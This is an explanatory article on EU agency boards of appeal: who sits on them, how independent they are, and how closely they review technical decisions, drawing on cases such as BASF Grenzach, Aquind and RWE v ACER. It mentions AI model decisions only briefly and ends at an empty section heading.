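# Expert boards of appeal in EU agencies, and whether frontier AI decisions need one

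## What is a board of appeal in an EU agency, and which decisions can it review?

A board of appeal is an independent panel inside an EU agency that reviews the agency's decisions when an affected party appeals. Ten EU agencies have one. A company that disagrees with one of these agencies about, for example, whether a chemical needs another toxicity test or whether a helicopter meets an airworthiness requirement must normally appeal to the board before it can go to court. The members are lawyers and, at the more technical agencies, also scientists or engineers.

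EU agencies are separate legal bodies, each created to do a defined and usually technical job. Pander Maat and Scholten (2021), in *The historical development of Boards of Appeal of EU agencies*, date the first two to 1975 and count 34 "decentralised" agencies. The Commission's "executive agencies", which help it run its own work, are separate and have no boards. Many of the 34 only gather information, give advice or coordinate national authorities. Some take decisions that bind private parties, and boards of appeal exist to review those decisions.

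Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires a binding decision of this kind to include a statement of reasons, full enough for the addressee to challenge the decision and for a court to review it. Whether the reasons are correct is a separate question, with its own tests.

The duty to give reasons applies to the boards too. In a digest of June 2025 rulings, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which comprises both EU courts, describes a dispute over a trade mark that joined the Italian word "nero" to the protected name Champagne. The trade mark office's board had applied a presumption that favoured the applicant. The General Court, which hears challenges to agency and board decisions, annulled the ruling because the board had not properly explained why the opponents' arguments, including the reputation of the Champagne name, failed to overturn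 that presumption. In the same month, the General Court rejected a similar complaint from a Latvian bank that had lost its licence, because the bank had taken part in the procedure and could understand why the decision went against it. So brief reasons can be enough if the addressee already knows the context.

### The ten agencies

Mladenović (2023), in *Peculiarities of the Action for Annulment*, lists the agencies whose decisions bind private parties and which therefore have a board:

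- the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs;
- the Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO), which grants rights over new plant varieties;
- the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA);
- the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA);
- the energy agency (ACER), through which the national energy regulators cooperate;
- the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA);
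- the three financial supervisors, for banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA), which share one joint board;
- the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks and calls its board an Appeal Panel.

*Introduction* (Chamon, Volpato and Eliantonio, 2022) traces the board of appeal model to the European Patent Office, an intergovernmental body outside the EU whose boards have worked since the 1970s. EUIPO (then under another name) and the plant variety office copied the design in the 1990s, and the other agencies followed. An agency that can take binding decisions now almost always gets a board, however few decisions it takes. The railway agency, which had existed since 2004, got its board in 2016 through the same reform that gave it the power to take binding decisions.

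The reason for having a board has changed over time. The trade mark office takes so many decisions that, without a board to filter them, disputes would swamp the General Court. Most later agencies don't have that volume. The Commission forecast 549 appeals at the chemicals agency for 2010, but the board's workload stayed modest. Chamon and colleagues argue that the boards at these agencies exist in large part for their expertise, because people who know the field can examine a technical decision more thoroughly than judges who do not.

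The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar body that is not on the list, the Administrative Board of Review, and the Latvian bank went there before it sued. But the ECB is an EU institution, not an agency. Its review board only gives an opinion, after which the ECB decides again, whereas an agency's board of appeal issues a ruling that binds the agency. In the Latvian case, the ECB's new decision was identical in content to the old one.

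### From the agency to the courts

An appeal first gives the agency a chance to correct its own decision. *Article 111 Interlocutory revision* (2020) of the aviation regulation requires EASA's executive director to rectify the decision within two months if the director considers the appeal well founded. This does not apply when the appellant is opposed by another private party, who would otherwise lose without a hearing. At the chemicals agency, *Article 93 Examination and decisions on appeal* (2007) has the executive director consult the board's chairman first and allows 30 days.

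If the agency stands by its decision, the board decides the appeal. It can dismiss the appeal as inadmissible, for instance because it came late or from someone with no right to appeal. Otherwise, it can reject the appeal as unfounded or uphold it. If the appeal succeeds, every board can send the case back to the agency, which must follow the board's reasoning when it decides again. Some boards can also use the agency's powers to make the new decision themselves, which lawyers call the power of substitution.

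According to Mladenović, only three boards have that power today: those of the trade mark office, the plant variety office and the chemicals agency. EASA's board lost it in September 2018 and the energy agency's board in July 2019, when new founding regulations came into force. The railway, financial and bank resolution boards also lack it. So when an appeal to EASA's board succeeds, the board sets the decision aside and the agency reconsiders the case within limits set by the board.

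The losing party can then bring an action for annulment in the General Court under Article 263 TFEU. Private parties can challenge only the board's decision. In an earlier group of energy cases, the General Court declared claims inadmissible to the extent that they targeted ACER's original decisions, according to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Applicants also cannot raise grounds that they did not put to the board, so a company has to build its technical case during the appeal to the board.

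Article 263 allows four grounds of annulment: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application, and misuse of powers. A scientific dispute has to fit within these grounds, and the court reviews it under a restrictive test called manifest error. When an agency has made a complex technical assessment, the court checks that the facts are accurate and the law correctly applied, then leaves the assessment alone unless the evidence makes it implausible. For example, if an agency reads a study as showing that a substance persists in river water, a judge who finds a rival reading somewhat more convincing must still uphold the agency. The board's task is wider, since it has to ask whether the reading is wrong, even if the error is not obvious.

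If the General Court annuls a board's decision, the agency must act on the judgment, and the court cannot tell it exactly how. In trade mark and plant variety cases, however, the court may also alter the board's decision, as it did in the Champagne case, where it upheld the opposition itself. The losing party in the General Court has two months to appeal to the Court of Justice, on points of law only.

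### Three boards compared

The rules differ most visibly on whether the contested decision applies while the appeal is pending. If the appeal has suspensive effect, nobody has to obey the decision until the board rules.

| | Chemicals agency (ECHA) | Aviation safety agency (EASA) | Trade mark office (EUIPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealable decisions | Registration of substances, research exemptions, data sharing between companies, evaluation of dossiers and substances; some decisions on biocides | Airworthiness and environmental certification, investigations of companies, fees, environmental labels for flights | Decisions of the office's first-level departments, such as refusals, oppositions and cancellations |
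| Time limit | Three months | Two months | Two months for the notice, four for the grounds |
| Suspensive effect | Yes, automatic | No, but the agency may suspend | Yes, automatic |
| Powers | Dismiss, annul, send back or substitute | Dismiss, or uphold and send back | Dismiss, annul, send back or substitute |

Under *Article 91 Decisions subject to appeal* (2007) of REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, an appeal automatically suspends the decision. This matters because many of the chemicals agency's decisions order a company to carry out expensive studies, some of them on animals, and no later ruling can undo a finished study. Aviation has the opposite rule. Under *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), an appeal did not suspend the decision, though the aviation agency could do so itself where circumstances permitted. The 2018 regulation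 that replaced it kept this arrangement. The difference probably reflects the harm that delay could cause. If the aviation agency has withdrawn a certificate on safety grounds, an automatic suspension would let the aircraft keep flying until the appeal ended.

The chemicals agency and the trade mark office differ on whether a court challenge delays a decision. An action in the General Court does not automatically suspend a chemicals decision, so a company that loses before the board must start complying even if it sues, unless the court grants interim relief. A ruling by a trade mark board takes effect only when the time for suing has run out or, if someone sues, when the court has dismissed the action.

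### What stays outside

A board hears only what its agency's legislation assigns to it. EASA's board has gained work recently: the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/446* (2026) adapted its organisation to cover environmental labels for flights as well as certificates, declarations, investigations and fees. At the chemicals agency the gaps are more striking. Article 91 of REACH lists registration, data-sharing and evaluation disputes, and some of the most contested decisions in chemicals law are missing from it:

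- restrictions, which ban or limit the making, sale or use of a substance;
- authorisations, which allow a company to go on using a listed dangerous substance for a particular purpose;
- the identification of a "substance of very high concern", the step that puts a chemical on the candidate list for authorisation.

The Commission adopts the first two, so a panel inside the agency could hardly review them. The exclusion of substance listings is harder to explain, because the agency itself adopts most of those decisions and they can depend on purely scientific questions, such as whether a chemical disrupts hormones. Challenges to all three go straight to the General Court, according to *The role of ECHA in the REACH evaluation and authorisation phases*, a guide by the law firm Fieldfisher. A manufacturer therefore gets a full technical review and a pause in the decision's effect when it disputes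 a single test request, but not when it disputes the listing of its main product.

The energy agency's board has a different gap, which the General Court confirmed on 25 June 2025 in two parallel judgments, *RWE Supply & Trading v ACER* and *Uniper Global Commodities v ACER*. Both companies sell balancing energy, the power that grid operators buy at short notice to keep supply and demand equal. In 2020 ACER approved a pricing method with a technical limit of plus or minus €99,999 per megawatt hour. In February 2022 it cut the limit to €15,000 for 48 months on the two European trading platforms. The board dismissed both companies' appeals in December 2022 without considering the merits, because it found that neither company had the right to appeal.

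That right depends on distinctions in Article 263. A private party can challenge an EU act in three situations, namely when the act is addressed to it, when the act concerns it directly and individually, or when the act is a regulatory act (a non-legislative rule of general application) that concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, an act concerns an applicant individually only if some peculiar attribute or circumstance singles the applicant out much as an addressee would be. ACER's regulation allows appeals to the board only in the first two situations. The price limit was addressed to the grid operators and affected every supplier in the same way, so RWE and Uniper, despite their size, fell into the third.

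The companies argued that this was unequal treatment, and the General Court accepted that the treatment differs. According to the court's digest, those who can go to the board get a full review of ACER's complex assessments, while those who cannot get only the court's limited review. The court found the difference justified because an addressee has a closer link to the decision than a company affected by a general rule. It added that such companies can sue directly, without going through the board. This did not help RWE and Uniper, because the time limit had long expired when they asked the court to annul ACER's original decision. The court refused to treat their mistake as excusable.

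Burelli (2026), in *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*, accepts that the court followed the natural reading of the text but criticises the result. If boards exist because some decisions are technically complex, she argues, then the complexity of the decision should determine who reviews it, and general rules are often the most complex. She adds that a company that cannot tell whether an act is regulatory, or whether it is individually concerned, has to file with both the board and the court or risk losing its chance of review. The court answered that parallel proceedings would occur anyway, since governments and EU institutions can always sue directly. Burelli reasonably finds this answer weak, because it gives no reason to keep the part of the risk that the legislature could remove. Even the ACER board had openly criticised the legislature's choice when it turned the companies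 away. Burelli's preferred remedy is to amend the regulation so that anyone who could sue under Article 263 can first appeal to the board.

Neither company appealed to the Court of Justice, so the judgments stand. They matter beyond energy because several other agencies' regulations, including those of ECHA, EBA and ESMA, have the same structure. Regulators often make their most consequential technical choices by setting a method or threshold for a whole market. A board built on this pattern would not hear a challenge to such a choice from the companies that must follow it, unless they could show individual concern.

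### The filter on further appeals

Since 1 May 2019, most disputes that have passed through a board have ended at the General Court. Article 58a of the Court of Justice's Statute, introduced on that date, lets a further appeal proceed only if it raises an issue "significant with respect to the unity, consistency or development of Union law". The appellant must show this in a separate request, and an error by the General Court is not enough by itself. Mladenović reports that parties brought 177 such appeals from then until the end of 2022, and that the Court of Justice let three proceed. It let three more proceed in 2023, and all six concerned trade marks or designs.

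The justification for the filter is that a board and a court have already examined the case, so a third round adds little. At first the filter covered only the trade mark, plant variety, chemicals and aviation boards. Mladenović cites one explanation for leaving out the energy agency, which is that member states wanted to keep two levels of court control in a politically sensitive field. The Court of Justice saw no good reason for the distinction and in November 2022 asked for the other boards to be added. The legislature adopted the proposal unchanged, according to Sampol Pucurull's *El control de legalidad de las resoluciones de salas de recurso* (2024). Since 1 September 2024 the filter has covered the boards of all ten agencies, as well as any independent board set up after 1 May 2019 that must hear a case before the General Court can. An EU board for decisions about AI models would fall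 under it automatically.

Sampol Pucurull, a judge of the General Court writing in a personal capacity, observes that the reform narrows access to the highest court and puts more weight on the boards' own examination. The reform applies its filter to "independent" boards without defining the term, and when he wrote, no EU court had ruled on what it means here. He suggests using the criteria that the Court of Justice applies to national tribunals, including how members are appointed and removed and who pays for the body. Using those criteria could be difficult, since Chamon and colleagues doubt that most of the existing boards would qualify as independent tribunals under human rights law.

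## Who sits on the boards, and how much technical knowledge do they bring?

Each appeal at the chemicals agency is decided by two lawyers and one technically qualified member chosen for scientific knowledge, with one vote each. Several other boards also decide appeals in panels of three, but the laws that created them set different requirements for what members should know.

| Board | Who decides an appeal | What members must know | Who appoints them |
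|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (ECHA) | Three members | Law or chemical safety, with at least one member from each side | The agency's Management Board, from a Commission list |
| Aviation (EASA) | Three members; the board can ask for two more | Law or aviation | The agency's Management Board, from a Commission list |
| Trade marks (EUIPO) | Three members, one in simple cases, nine in the "Grand Board" | Law, for at least two of the three | The Council for the president and chairs, the Management Board for the rest |
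| Plant varieties (CPVO) | Three members; the board can call in two more | Law or plant science | The Council for the chair; the others come from a standing list |
| Railways (ERA) | Three members | Qualifications for the Commission's list | The agency's Management Board, from a Commission list |
| Energy (ACER) | Six members | Senior experience at a regulator, competition authority or similar body | The agency's Administrative Board, on a Commission proposal |
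| Finance (EBA, EIOPA, ESMA) | Six members | A record in financial services, with enough legal expertise among them | Each of the three agencies appoints two, from a Commission shortlist |
| Bank resolution (SRB) | Five members | A record in banking or bank resolution | The SRB itself |

The two-to-one majority of lawyers at ECHA is a matter of practice. The Commission's 2008 procedural rules require only at least one legally qualified and at least one technically qualified member on every appeal, so a panel of two scientists and a lawyer would also be lawful. A 2007 Commission regulation requires the technical member to have a university degree and substantial professional experience in assessing or managing the risks of chemicals, and the lawyers to have a law degree and recognised experience in EU law.

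The aviation agency's board has a similar design. The 2018 aviation regulation provides for a chairperson and two other members but leaves their qualifications to the Commission. The Commission's original 2004 rules provided for both lawyers and technically qualified members with professional experience in certification. Members may work part-time, which suits a board that receives few appeals.

EUIPO's boards are specialist in another sense. Their members deal with trade marks and designs all year round, but most are lawyers, because the usual disputes depend on legal tests, such as whether shoppers would confuse two names, and require little engineering knowledge.

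Plant variety disputes need scientists, because a breeder gets protection only if growing trials show that the variety is distinct, uniform and stable. At the plant variety office, a legally trained chair picks the other two board members for each case from a standing list that includes plant specialists, so the chair can choose someone who knows the crop in question. The chemicals agency's board doesn't match expertise to the case in this way, because the same technical member sits on nearly every case.

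The energy and finance boards draw on a third kind of knowledge, experience in regulation or in the industry. This can put expertise and independence in conflict. A member of ACER's board of appeal may be a serving senior official of a national energy regulator, and the national regulators together must endorse most of ACER's decisions before the agency adopts them. The person who best understands a contested pricing method may therefore work for an authority that voted for it. That member can step aside from the case, but the board then loses the expertise they were appointed for.

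### One scientist on a panel of three

Chemical disputes range over toxicology, the breakdown of substances in soil and water, and the statistics of animal studies, and nobody is expert in all of these. The board of appeal has three members in total. The EU looks for much more breadth when it sets up a body to give scientific advice. For example, a new founding regulation for the chemicals agency, which the EU's legislators have agreed but not finished adopting, will bring the committee that assesses the safety of cosmetic ingredients into the agency. Under the agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), that committee will have 20 to 25 members, who must have expertise in fields such as toxicology, medicine, chemistry or exposure assessment. The agency should aim for at least two people per field.

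The comparison is a little unfair to the board, because an advisory committee has to form its own opinion from the data, whereas a board answers the objections an appellant raises, after both sides have explained their science in writing and often at a hearing. The board can also commission an opinion from an outside expert. A member with general training in chemical risk can probably follow most of these arguments and notice when one side avoids a question. But a specialist in the disputed method would bring much more knowledge to the panel, and if the members disagree about a study, the two lawyers can outvote the scientist.

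Some contested decisions also have considerable expert support when they reach the board. If a national authority proposes changes to a draft decision that orders new tests, the draft goes to the agency's Member State Committee, on which each country has one member. The agency can adopt the decision itself only if the committee agrees unanimously. On appeal, the board may then have to overturn a decision that the whole committee supported.

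The Commission's 2018 REACH Review, a periodic assessment of how the chemicals regulation was working, called the board "a vulnerable body" because it relied on so few members. Every appeal needs a technically qualified member, and the board has only one in post. If that person resigns, falls ill or has a conflict of interest, an alternate has to step in, often from another job, and learn the file from the beginning. In 2018 the board's registry, which handles its files and supports its members, had nine staff. Five were lawyers, leaving at most four people for administration and any scientific support.

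REACH has not changed on this point since the review. It provides for three members and their alternates, and for additional members if a backlog of appeals builds up. But the Management Board can appoint additional members only on the recommendation of the executive director, who runs the agency whose decisions are under appeal. A director with no interest in a stronger board could prevent these appointments by not recommending anyone.

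### Independence from the agency

At the chemicals agency, the Management Board, not the executive director, appoints the members of the Board of Appeal. It must choose from a list of qualified candidates that the Commission draws up after publishing a call for applications. The Management Board includes representatives of the member states, the Commission and the European Parliament, and interest groups also sit on it without a vote.

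Members serve five-year terms, renewable once. They may not do other work for the agency or take instructions from anyone. During a term, only the Commission can remove a member, on serious grounds and after hearing the Management Board's opinion.

EUIPO's rules protect board members more strongly against removal but less strongly against pressure over renewal. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss a member, so neither the office nor the Commission can do it alone. But the Management Board can extend an ordinary member's five-year term repeatedly until retirement age, so anyone who wants to make a career there needs its goodwill every five years. ECHA allows only one renewal, which limits this pressure to the first term. However, its board loses each member's accumulated knowledge after ten years at most, which is a serious drawback when only one member is a scientist.

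Funding ties the boards more closely to their agencies. ECHA pays its board's members and registry. Under the agreed text, the executive director will draft the agency's annual budget, including its staff posts, and authorise the spending, while the Management Board adopts the budget. Similarly, at EUIPO the president of the boards sends their spending needs to the executive director, who prepares the estimates. The articles on the board in ECHA's agreed text contain no rule on members' pay or on who appraises their work, which is odd because the text goes into detail about how committee members earn their fees.

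The conflict-of-interest rules are more complete. Members of ECHA's board must stay out of an appeal if they have a personal interest in it, have represented one of the parties in the proceedings, or took part in the contested decision. Any party can object to a member on these grounds or any other suspicion of bias, but not because of the member's nationality. The rest of the board then rules on the objection, with an alternate replacing the challenged member.

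The procedure itself requires the executive director to consult the chairperson before correcting a decision. If no correction follows, the same chairperson may hear the appeal. The agreed text keeps the duty to consult.

### Is a board of appeal a tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. If a board is a tribunal, a company can insist on those guarantees during the appeal. If it is only a department of the agency, the guarantees apply when the case reaches court, and whether the company gets a fair hearing depends on how thoroughly the court reviews the case.

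In *Procter & Gamble v OHIM* (2002), the General Court held that the trade mark office's boards are not tribunals and that their proceedings are administrative. It relied on the doctrine of functional continuity, under which a board continues the work of the office's first-level decision-makers and can decide the case anew with the same powers.

Court procedure supports that view. When someone challenges a board's ruling in the General Court, the agency is the defendant, even if the board overruled the agency's own staff. And since the ruling counts as the agency's own act, the agency cannot sue to overturn it. A lower court, by contrast, does not become the defendant when someone appeals its ruling.

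The opposing argument is that boards of appeal do well on most of the Court of Justice's criteria for national tribunals. These include whether the body is established by law, is permanent, has compulsory jurisdiction, hears both sides, applies rules of law and is independent. At the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), the appellant and the agency's staff oppose each other as parties, exchange written arguments and can speak at a hearing, and the outcome binds the agency. On independence, the Court looks for rules on appointment, length of service, withdrawal from cases and dismissal that are good enough to remove reasonable doubt about outside pressure. ECHA has rules on each of these subjects, but it is harder to say whether they remove the doubt, given who controls the budget and the first renewal of members' terms.

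Such doubts came to matter at the European Patent Office, whose boards were the original model. Its rules had long protected individual board members from instructions, but the chairman of its highest board was also a vice-president of the office, under the authority of the office's president. In 2014 that board accepted an objection that this double role made him appear partial. A reform in 2016 gave the boards their own president, and they later moved from the office's Munich headquarters to a nearby town. Protecting individual members had not been enough while the office still managed the boards.

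The question may not be all or nothing. The European Court of Human Rights allows a body that is not an independent tribunal to decide first, as long as a court with sufficient powers can review the decision. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector had ruled against a landowner. The inspector was not independent enough, because the government could withdraw his authority, and the reviewing court could not decide the facts again. The European Court still found no violation, partly because planning is a specialised field and partly because the inspector's procedure had safeguards like those of a court.

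The same reasoning applies fairly well to EU agencies. The General Court's limited review of scientific questions is easier to defend if an expert panel with court-like safeguards has already examined them, even if that panel is not a tribunal. It also means that the less independent a board is, the more the court has to make up for, which is difficult when it reviews only for manifest error.

### The new regulation for the chemicals agency

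In July 2025 the Commission proposed moving the rules on ECHA's organisation out of REACH and into a separate law, usually called the ECHA Basic Regulation. The board of appeal was never a main point of dispute. The Council of the EU's negotiating mandate of December 2025, set out in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), kept in its recitals the Commission's plan for the Management Board to appoint the members of the board of appeal and for the existing board and its registry to continue. The agreed text of July 2026 repeats both points.

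Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 29 April 2026 by 526 votes to 56, with 69 abstentions (European Parliament, *European Chemicals Agency and amending regulations*, 2026). On 30 June, the Council announced that the two institutions had reached a provisional agreement (National Law Review, *Council of the EU and EP Reach Provisional Agreement for Stronger ECHA*, 2026). The changes that drew attention concerned the budget and the scientific committees. For instance, the Commission had wanted each country to nominate at least two members to the risk assessment and socio-economic committees, but the agreement requires one.

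The board will still have a chairperson and two other members, with equal votes and five-year terms that can be renewed once. The most useful change from REACH is that the board's chairperson, rather than the executive director, will recommend additional members. Removing a member also becomes a little safer, because the Commission will still decide but only on a proposal from the Management Board. Members and alternates will have to publish a declaration of interests every year, as members of the scientific committees do.

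These changes address the independence problem better than the shortage of expertise. The chairperson can ask for additional members only if the board needs them to process appeals "at a satisfactory rate". A chairperson who wanted a second toxicologist for one difficult case, with no backlog, would have no clear basis for asking. The text lists chemical safety, natural sciences and regulatory and judicial procedures as the relevant fields but does not fix how many members must be scientists. The Commission will set the qualifications and regulate the use of alternates and additional members in implementing acts, detailed rules that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. It could therefore still address the weakness it identified in its 2018 review, for example by making it easier to call in an alternate who knows the subject of a particular appeal.

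The regulation was not yet law in early December 2026, and no news of the Council's adoption had appeared. Parliament approved the agreement in its first November session, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from its research service, EPRS. The Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *8 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reported that the vote was 561 to 13 and that formal adoption was still to come. Until the regulation takes effect, the REACH rules still govern the board, and the executive director decides whether to recommend additional members.

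## How closely may a board examine an agency's technical reasons?

The scope of review determines which questions and evidence a reviewer may consider, and the intensity of review determines how closely the reviewer may test the agency's assessment within that scope. The two limits are independent, so a board could consider only the two points an appellant raises and still examine both in depth. The regulations that created the boards contain very little on either limit, so the EU courts have worked them out in disputes about trade marks, chemicals and power cables.

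### A fresh assessment at the trade mark office

EUIPO's boards have the widest scope. The leading case is *OHIM v Kaul* (C-29/05 P), which the Court of Justice decided in 2007, when the office was called OHIM. Kaul owned the mark CAPOL and opposed an application to register ARCOL. After losing in the first-level department, it offered the board new evidence about its mark, but the board refused to look at it because it believed it had no power to do so. The Court disagreed, holding that a party has no right to have late evidence considered, but the board has discretion to consider it and must exercise that discretion.

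Later cases have relied more on the Court's description of the purpose of an appeal at the office, which is for the board to examine the case afresh and in full, on the law and on the facts. In a judgment about chemicals that summarised the trade mark case law, the General Court (2019) explained that a EUIPO board must ask whether the office could lawfully take the same decision on the day the board rules, not just whether the appellant has found a mistake in the first decision. The appellant's arguments do not, in principle, limit what the board examines. Under this functional continuity, if an examiner refused a name as descriptive because of a bad dictionary entry, the board can consult better dictionaries itself and refuse the name again for a sounder reason.

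Two features of trade mark law support this approach. First, the boards follow the same procedural rules as the first-level departments, including the office's duty to investigate the facts on its own initiative. That duty has exceptions, notably when one company relies on its earlier mark against another. Second, a board can replace the department's decision with its own, and in a 2003 case about the mark KLEENCARE, the General Court treated that power as a guide to how far the board's examination must go.

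### BASF Grenzach and the limits of scope

REACH gives the chemicals agency's board the same power in almost the same words, and BASF Grenzach argued that the trade mark doctrine should apply there too. The company was the only registrant of triclosan, an antibacterial used in cosmetics, and in 2014 ECHA ordered it to carry out several tests. The board of appeal struck out one request for information in December 2016 and upheld the rest. In the General Court, the company complained that the board had looked only for manifest errors and had refused to examine scientific data the company relied on. It argued that the board should have decided the whole question again, using the best data available when it ruled, including data that emerged during the appeal. On this argument, the board would also have taken on the agency's burden of proof and had to justify the tests afresh.

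The company's complaint combined the scope of the board's review with its intensity, and the General Court considered them separately. The company lost on scope. In its judgment of 20 September 2019, the court noted that nothing in REACH or the board's procedural rules requires a fresh assessment. It then considered the procedure for appeals to ECHA's board. An appellant must put its arguments and evidence in the notice of appeal, and the agency responds as the opposing party. After that, neither side can add evidence without a good reason for the delay, or add a new ground unless it rests on law or facts that came to light during the proceedings. The court concluded that the appellant's arguments define the dispute. The board therefore examines only whether those arguments reveal an error, along with the few points it must always raise itself.

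BASF Grenzach argued that if the exception for late evidence lets the board consider newer science, the legislature must have wanted the board to redo the assessment. The court replied that the exception only determines when a party may still file evidence. EUIPO's rule on late evidence applies to the first-level departments as well as the boards, so it fits a single continuous procedure, while ECHA's rule does not.

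The matching wording on the boards' powers did not help the company either. According to the court, the ECHA provision applies only after the board has found the appeal well founded, and has no bearing on how the board reaches that finding. The court accepted that the trade mark provision, read alone, has the same structure. But at EUIPO the procedural rules for first-level decisions also apply to the boards, and at ECHA they do not. They could hardly apply there, because the board could then overturn an order only with the unanimous agreement of the Member State Committee, which had approved the order.

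Some of the court's other reasons concern the type of decision under appeal. National experts draft and negotiate these orders while the facts are still uncertain, and the court saw nothing in the legislation that required the board to repeat their work. A fresh assessment would also make the appeal longer and, since an appeal suspends the order, delay the tests that should reveal whether a chemical is dangerous. BASF Grenzach had cited the automatic suspension to support its case, as another feature that ECHA's board shares with EUIPO's, but the court treated it as a reason against a fresh assessment.

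The court also thought that a company facing an order needs less from an appeal than a trade mark applicant does. The applicant needs a decision on its application, so the board may as well make that decision itself. An order for studies can cost far more than a refused registration, but the company gets what it needs if the board cancels an order that rests on an error.

An appellant at ECHA therefore has to show an error in the scientific reasoning behind the assessment, not just argue that the result should have been different. How widely this requirement applies depends on which of the court's reasons one relies on. The reasoning about written pleadings covers every appeal to ECHA's board, because the same procedural rules govern them all. The reasoning about national experts covers only decisions that those experts help to make, so it would give the requirement little support in, say,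 a dispute between two companies over sharing data.

### More than a search for manifest errors

BASF Grenzach lost its case, but the court largely agreed with its view of how closely ECHA's board of appeal should review the agency's decisions. The court held that the board must not limit itself to looking for manifest errors, as EU judges do. It inferred from the qualifications required of the board's technical member that the legislature wanted the board to be able to judge complex science itself. The board must therefore decide whether the appellant's arguments reveal an error, obvious or not, in the science or the law.

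Germany challenged the board's powers from the opposite direction in *Germany v ECHA* (2019), which the General Court decided the same day. The Member State Committee had unanimously agreed on a set of tests for benpat, a rubber additive, and the board had then cancelled part of the set. Germany, whose own authority had drafted the testing order, argued that the board may check such decisions only for procedural faults. It said the member states make the real decision, because their experts sit on the committee and ECHA formally adopts what the committee agrees. It also argued that the board, as part of ECHA, cannot have more power than ECHA has. Germany denied that companies would lose protection, because a board ruling upholding an order would reproduce the order's scientific findings, and the company could contest those findings in court.

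The court rejected each step of Germany's argument. ECHA adopts the decision, the committee is itself a body of ECHA, and an appeal to the board covers the whole decision, whoever drafted it. The court's strongest point concerns legal protection. In court, a company can challenge only the board's ruling. If the board had no power to examine the science, the court could not fault it for failing to do so, and a scientific mistake in ECHA's decision would not make the board's ruling unlawful, so nobody would ever review the science. Germany's reading would also force a company with a purely scientific complaint to bring an appeal it could not win.

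The court did protect the committee's role when the board replaces a faulty order with its own decision. The board must first consider whether doing so would bypass the member states. If it sends the case back instead, the member states take part again, and ECHA can depart from the board's reasoning only if the circumstances change. In BASF Grenzach's case the court used the same point to separate the board's powers from the scope of its review, so a board may be able to replace a decision without having to reassess all the evidence behind it.

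Oddly, the law provides weaker review when national experts disagree. If the Member State Committee agrees unanimously, ECHA adopts the order and the company can have the board examine the science closely. If the committee disagrees, the Commission decides, and the company goes straight to the General Court, which looks only for manifest error. Germany cited this mismatch as a reason to restrict the board. The court answered that the legislature had deliberately sent some decisions to the board and others to the courts. That answers Germany's argument well but does little to justify the arrangement.

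### Aquind and the energy agency's board

Meanwhile, ACER's board was still checking only for manifest errors. A case brought by Aquind, a British company that wanted to build an electricity cable, or interconnector, between Britain and France, ended this practice. EU rules restrict how the owners of such cables may use part of their revenue and require them to give others access on regulated terms. A 2009 regulation allowed temporary exemptions if a project met six conditions. One was that the investment was so risky that it would not go ahead without the exemption.

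According to the General Court's *Judgments nº T-735/18 of Tribunal General de la Unión Europea* (2020), Aquind applied for an exemption in May 2017. The French and British regulators could not agree, so the decision passed to ACER, which refused the exemption in June 2018. ACER found that Aquind met five of the conditions but not the one on risk. The project had just become an EU "project of common interest", which allowed Aquind to ask for the costs to be shared between countries. Aquind had not asked, so ACER could not rule out that financial support was available, and it found the other risks insufficient or unproven.

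Aquind appealed on 17 August. The board heard five of the company's experts on 26 September and dismissed the appeal on 17 October, the end of the two months the law allowed. It reasoned that the conditions for an exemption required a complex assessment, that EU courts review such assessments only for manifest error, and that the board should do the same. It also placed a heavy burden on Aquind, which had to show that no investor of any kind would have funded the cable without an exemption.

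The General Court annulled the board's decision in November 2020 because the board had misunderstood its task. The court also found that the board had in effect added a seventh condition for an exemption, by requiring Aquind to have first sought shared funding and failed to get it.

ACER took the case to the Court of Justice. In his opinion of 15 September 2022, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona noted that there was settled case law on the trade mark and plant variety boards but not on the others, whose decisions were reaching the General Court more and more often. ACER argued that its board could not work like ECHA's because it had different objectives, procedures and staff rules, and only two months to rule. The board itself used similar reasoning in another case, citing its time limit, resources, composition and the need for an efficient procedure. These objections have some force,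 since six people had two months to hear both sides and judge the finances of a major infrastructure project.

In March 2023, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. According to the digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union, it relied first on the wording of ACER's founding regulation, which did not limit the board to checking for manifest errors. It then reasoned that the legislature gives agencies with power over complex technical matters review bodies of lawyers and technical experts so that the people affected have a quick, specialised and inexpensive remedy. The Court considered ACER's board members able to carry out a full review of complex technical and economic assessments because they must have experience in the energy sector.

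Finally, if the board looked only for manifest error in ACER's assessment, and the General Court then reviewed the board's assessment in the same way, the result would be what the Court called a "limited review of a limited review", and neither body would ask whether ACER was simply wrong. The Court held that this does not give a company refused an exemption effective judicial protection.

The Court more briefly rejected ACER's practical objections, holding that the differences between ACER's board and ECHA's could not change the intensity of review and dismissing the argument based on the board's short deadline. By then a new ACER regulation had extended the deadline to four months. The General Court (2023), citing the Court of Justice, treated the extension as a sign that the legislature wanted the board to have enough time for a full review. Neither court examined whether four months is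 enough. On this approach, the legislature must provide the time and staff that the standard of review requires, and a board cannot lower the standard because it lacks them.

The word "full" can mislead because it describes the scope of review in *Kaul*, where the board examines the entire case again, but the intensity of review in *Aquind*. In *Aquind*, the Court required ACER's board to test the agency's technical reasoning thoroughly, which is different from asking it to search for faults that the appellant had missed. Oosterhuis (2023) calls this standard "full review" in *The CJEU Judgment in C-46/21 P, Aquind v ACER* and describes the boards as expert mechanisms for resolving conflicts.

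### What happened after the ruling

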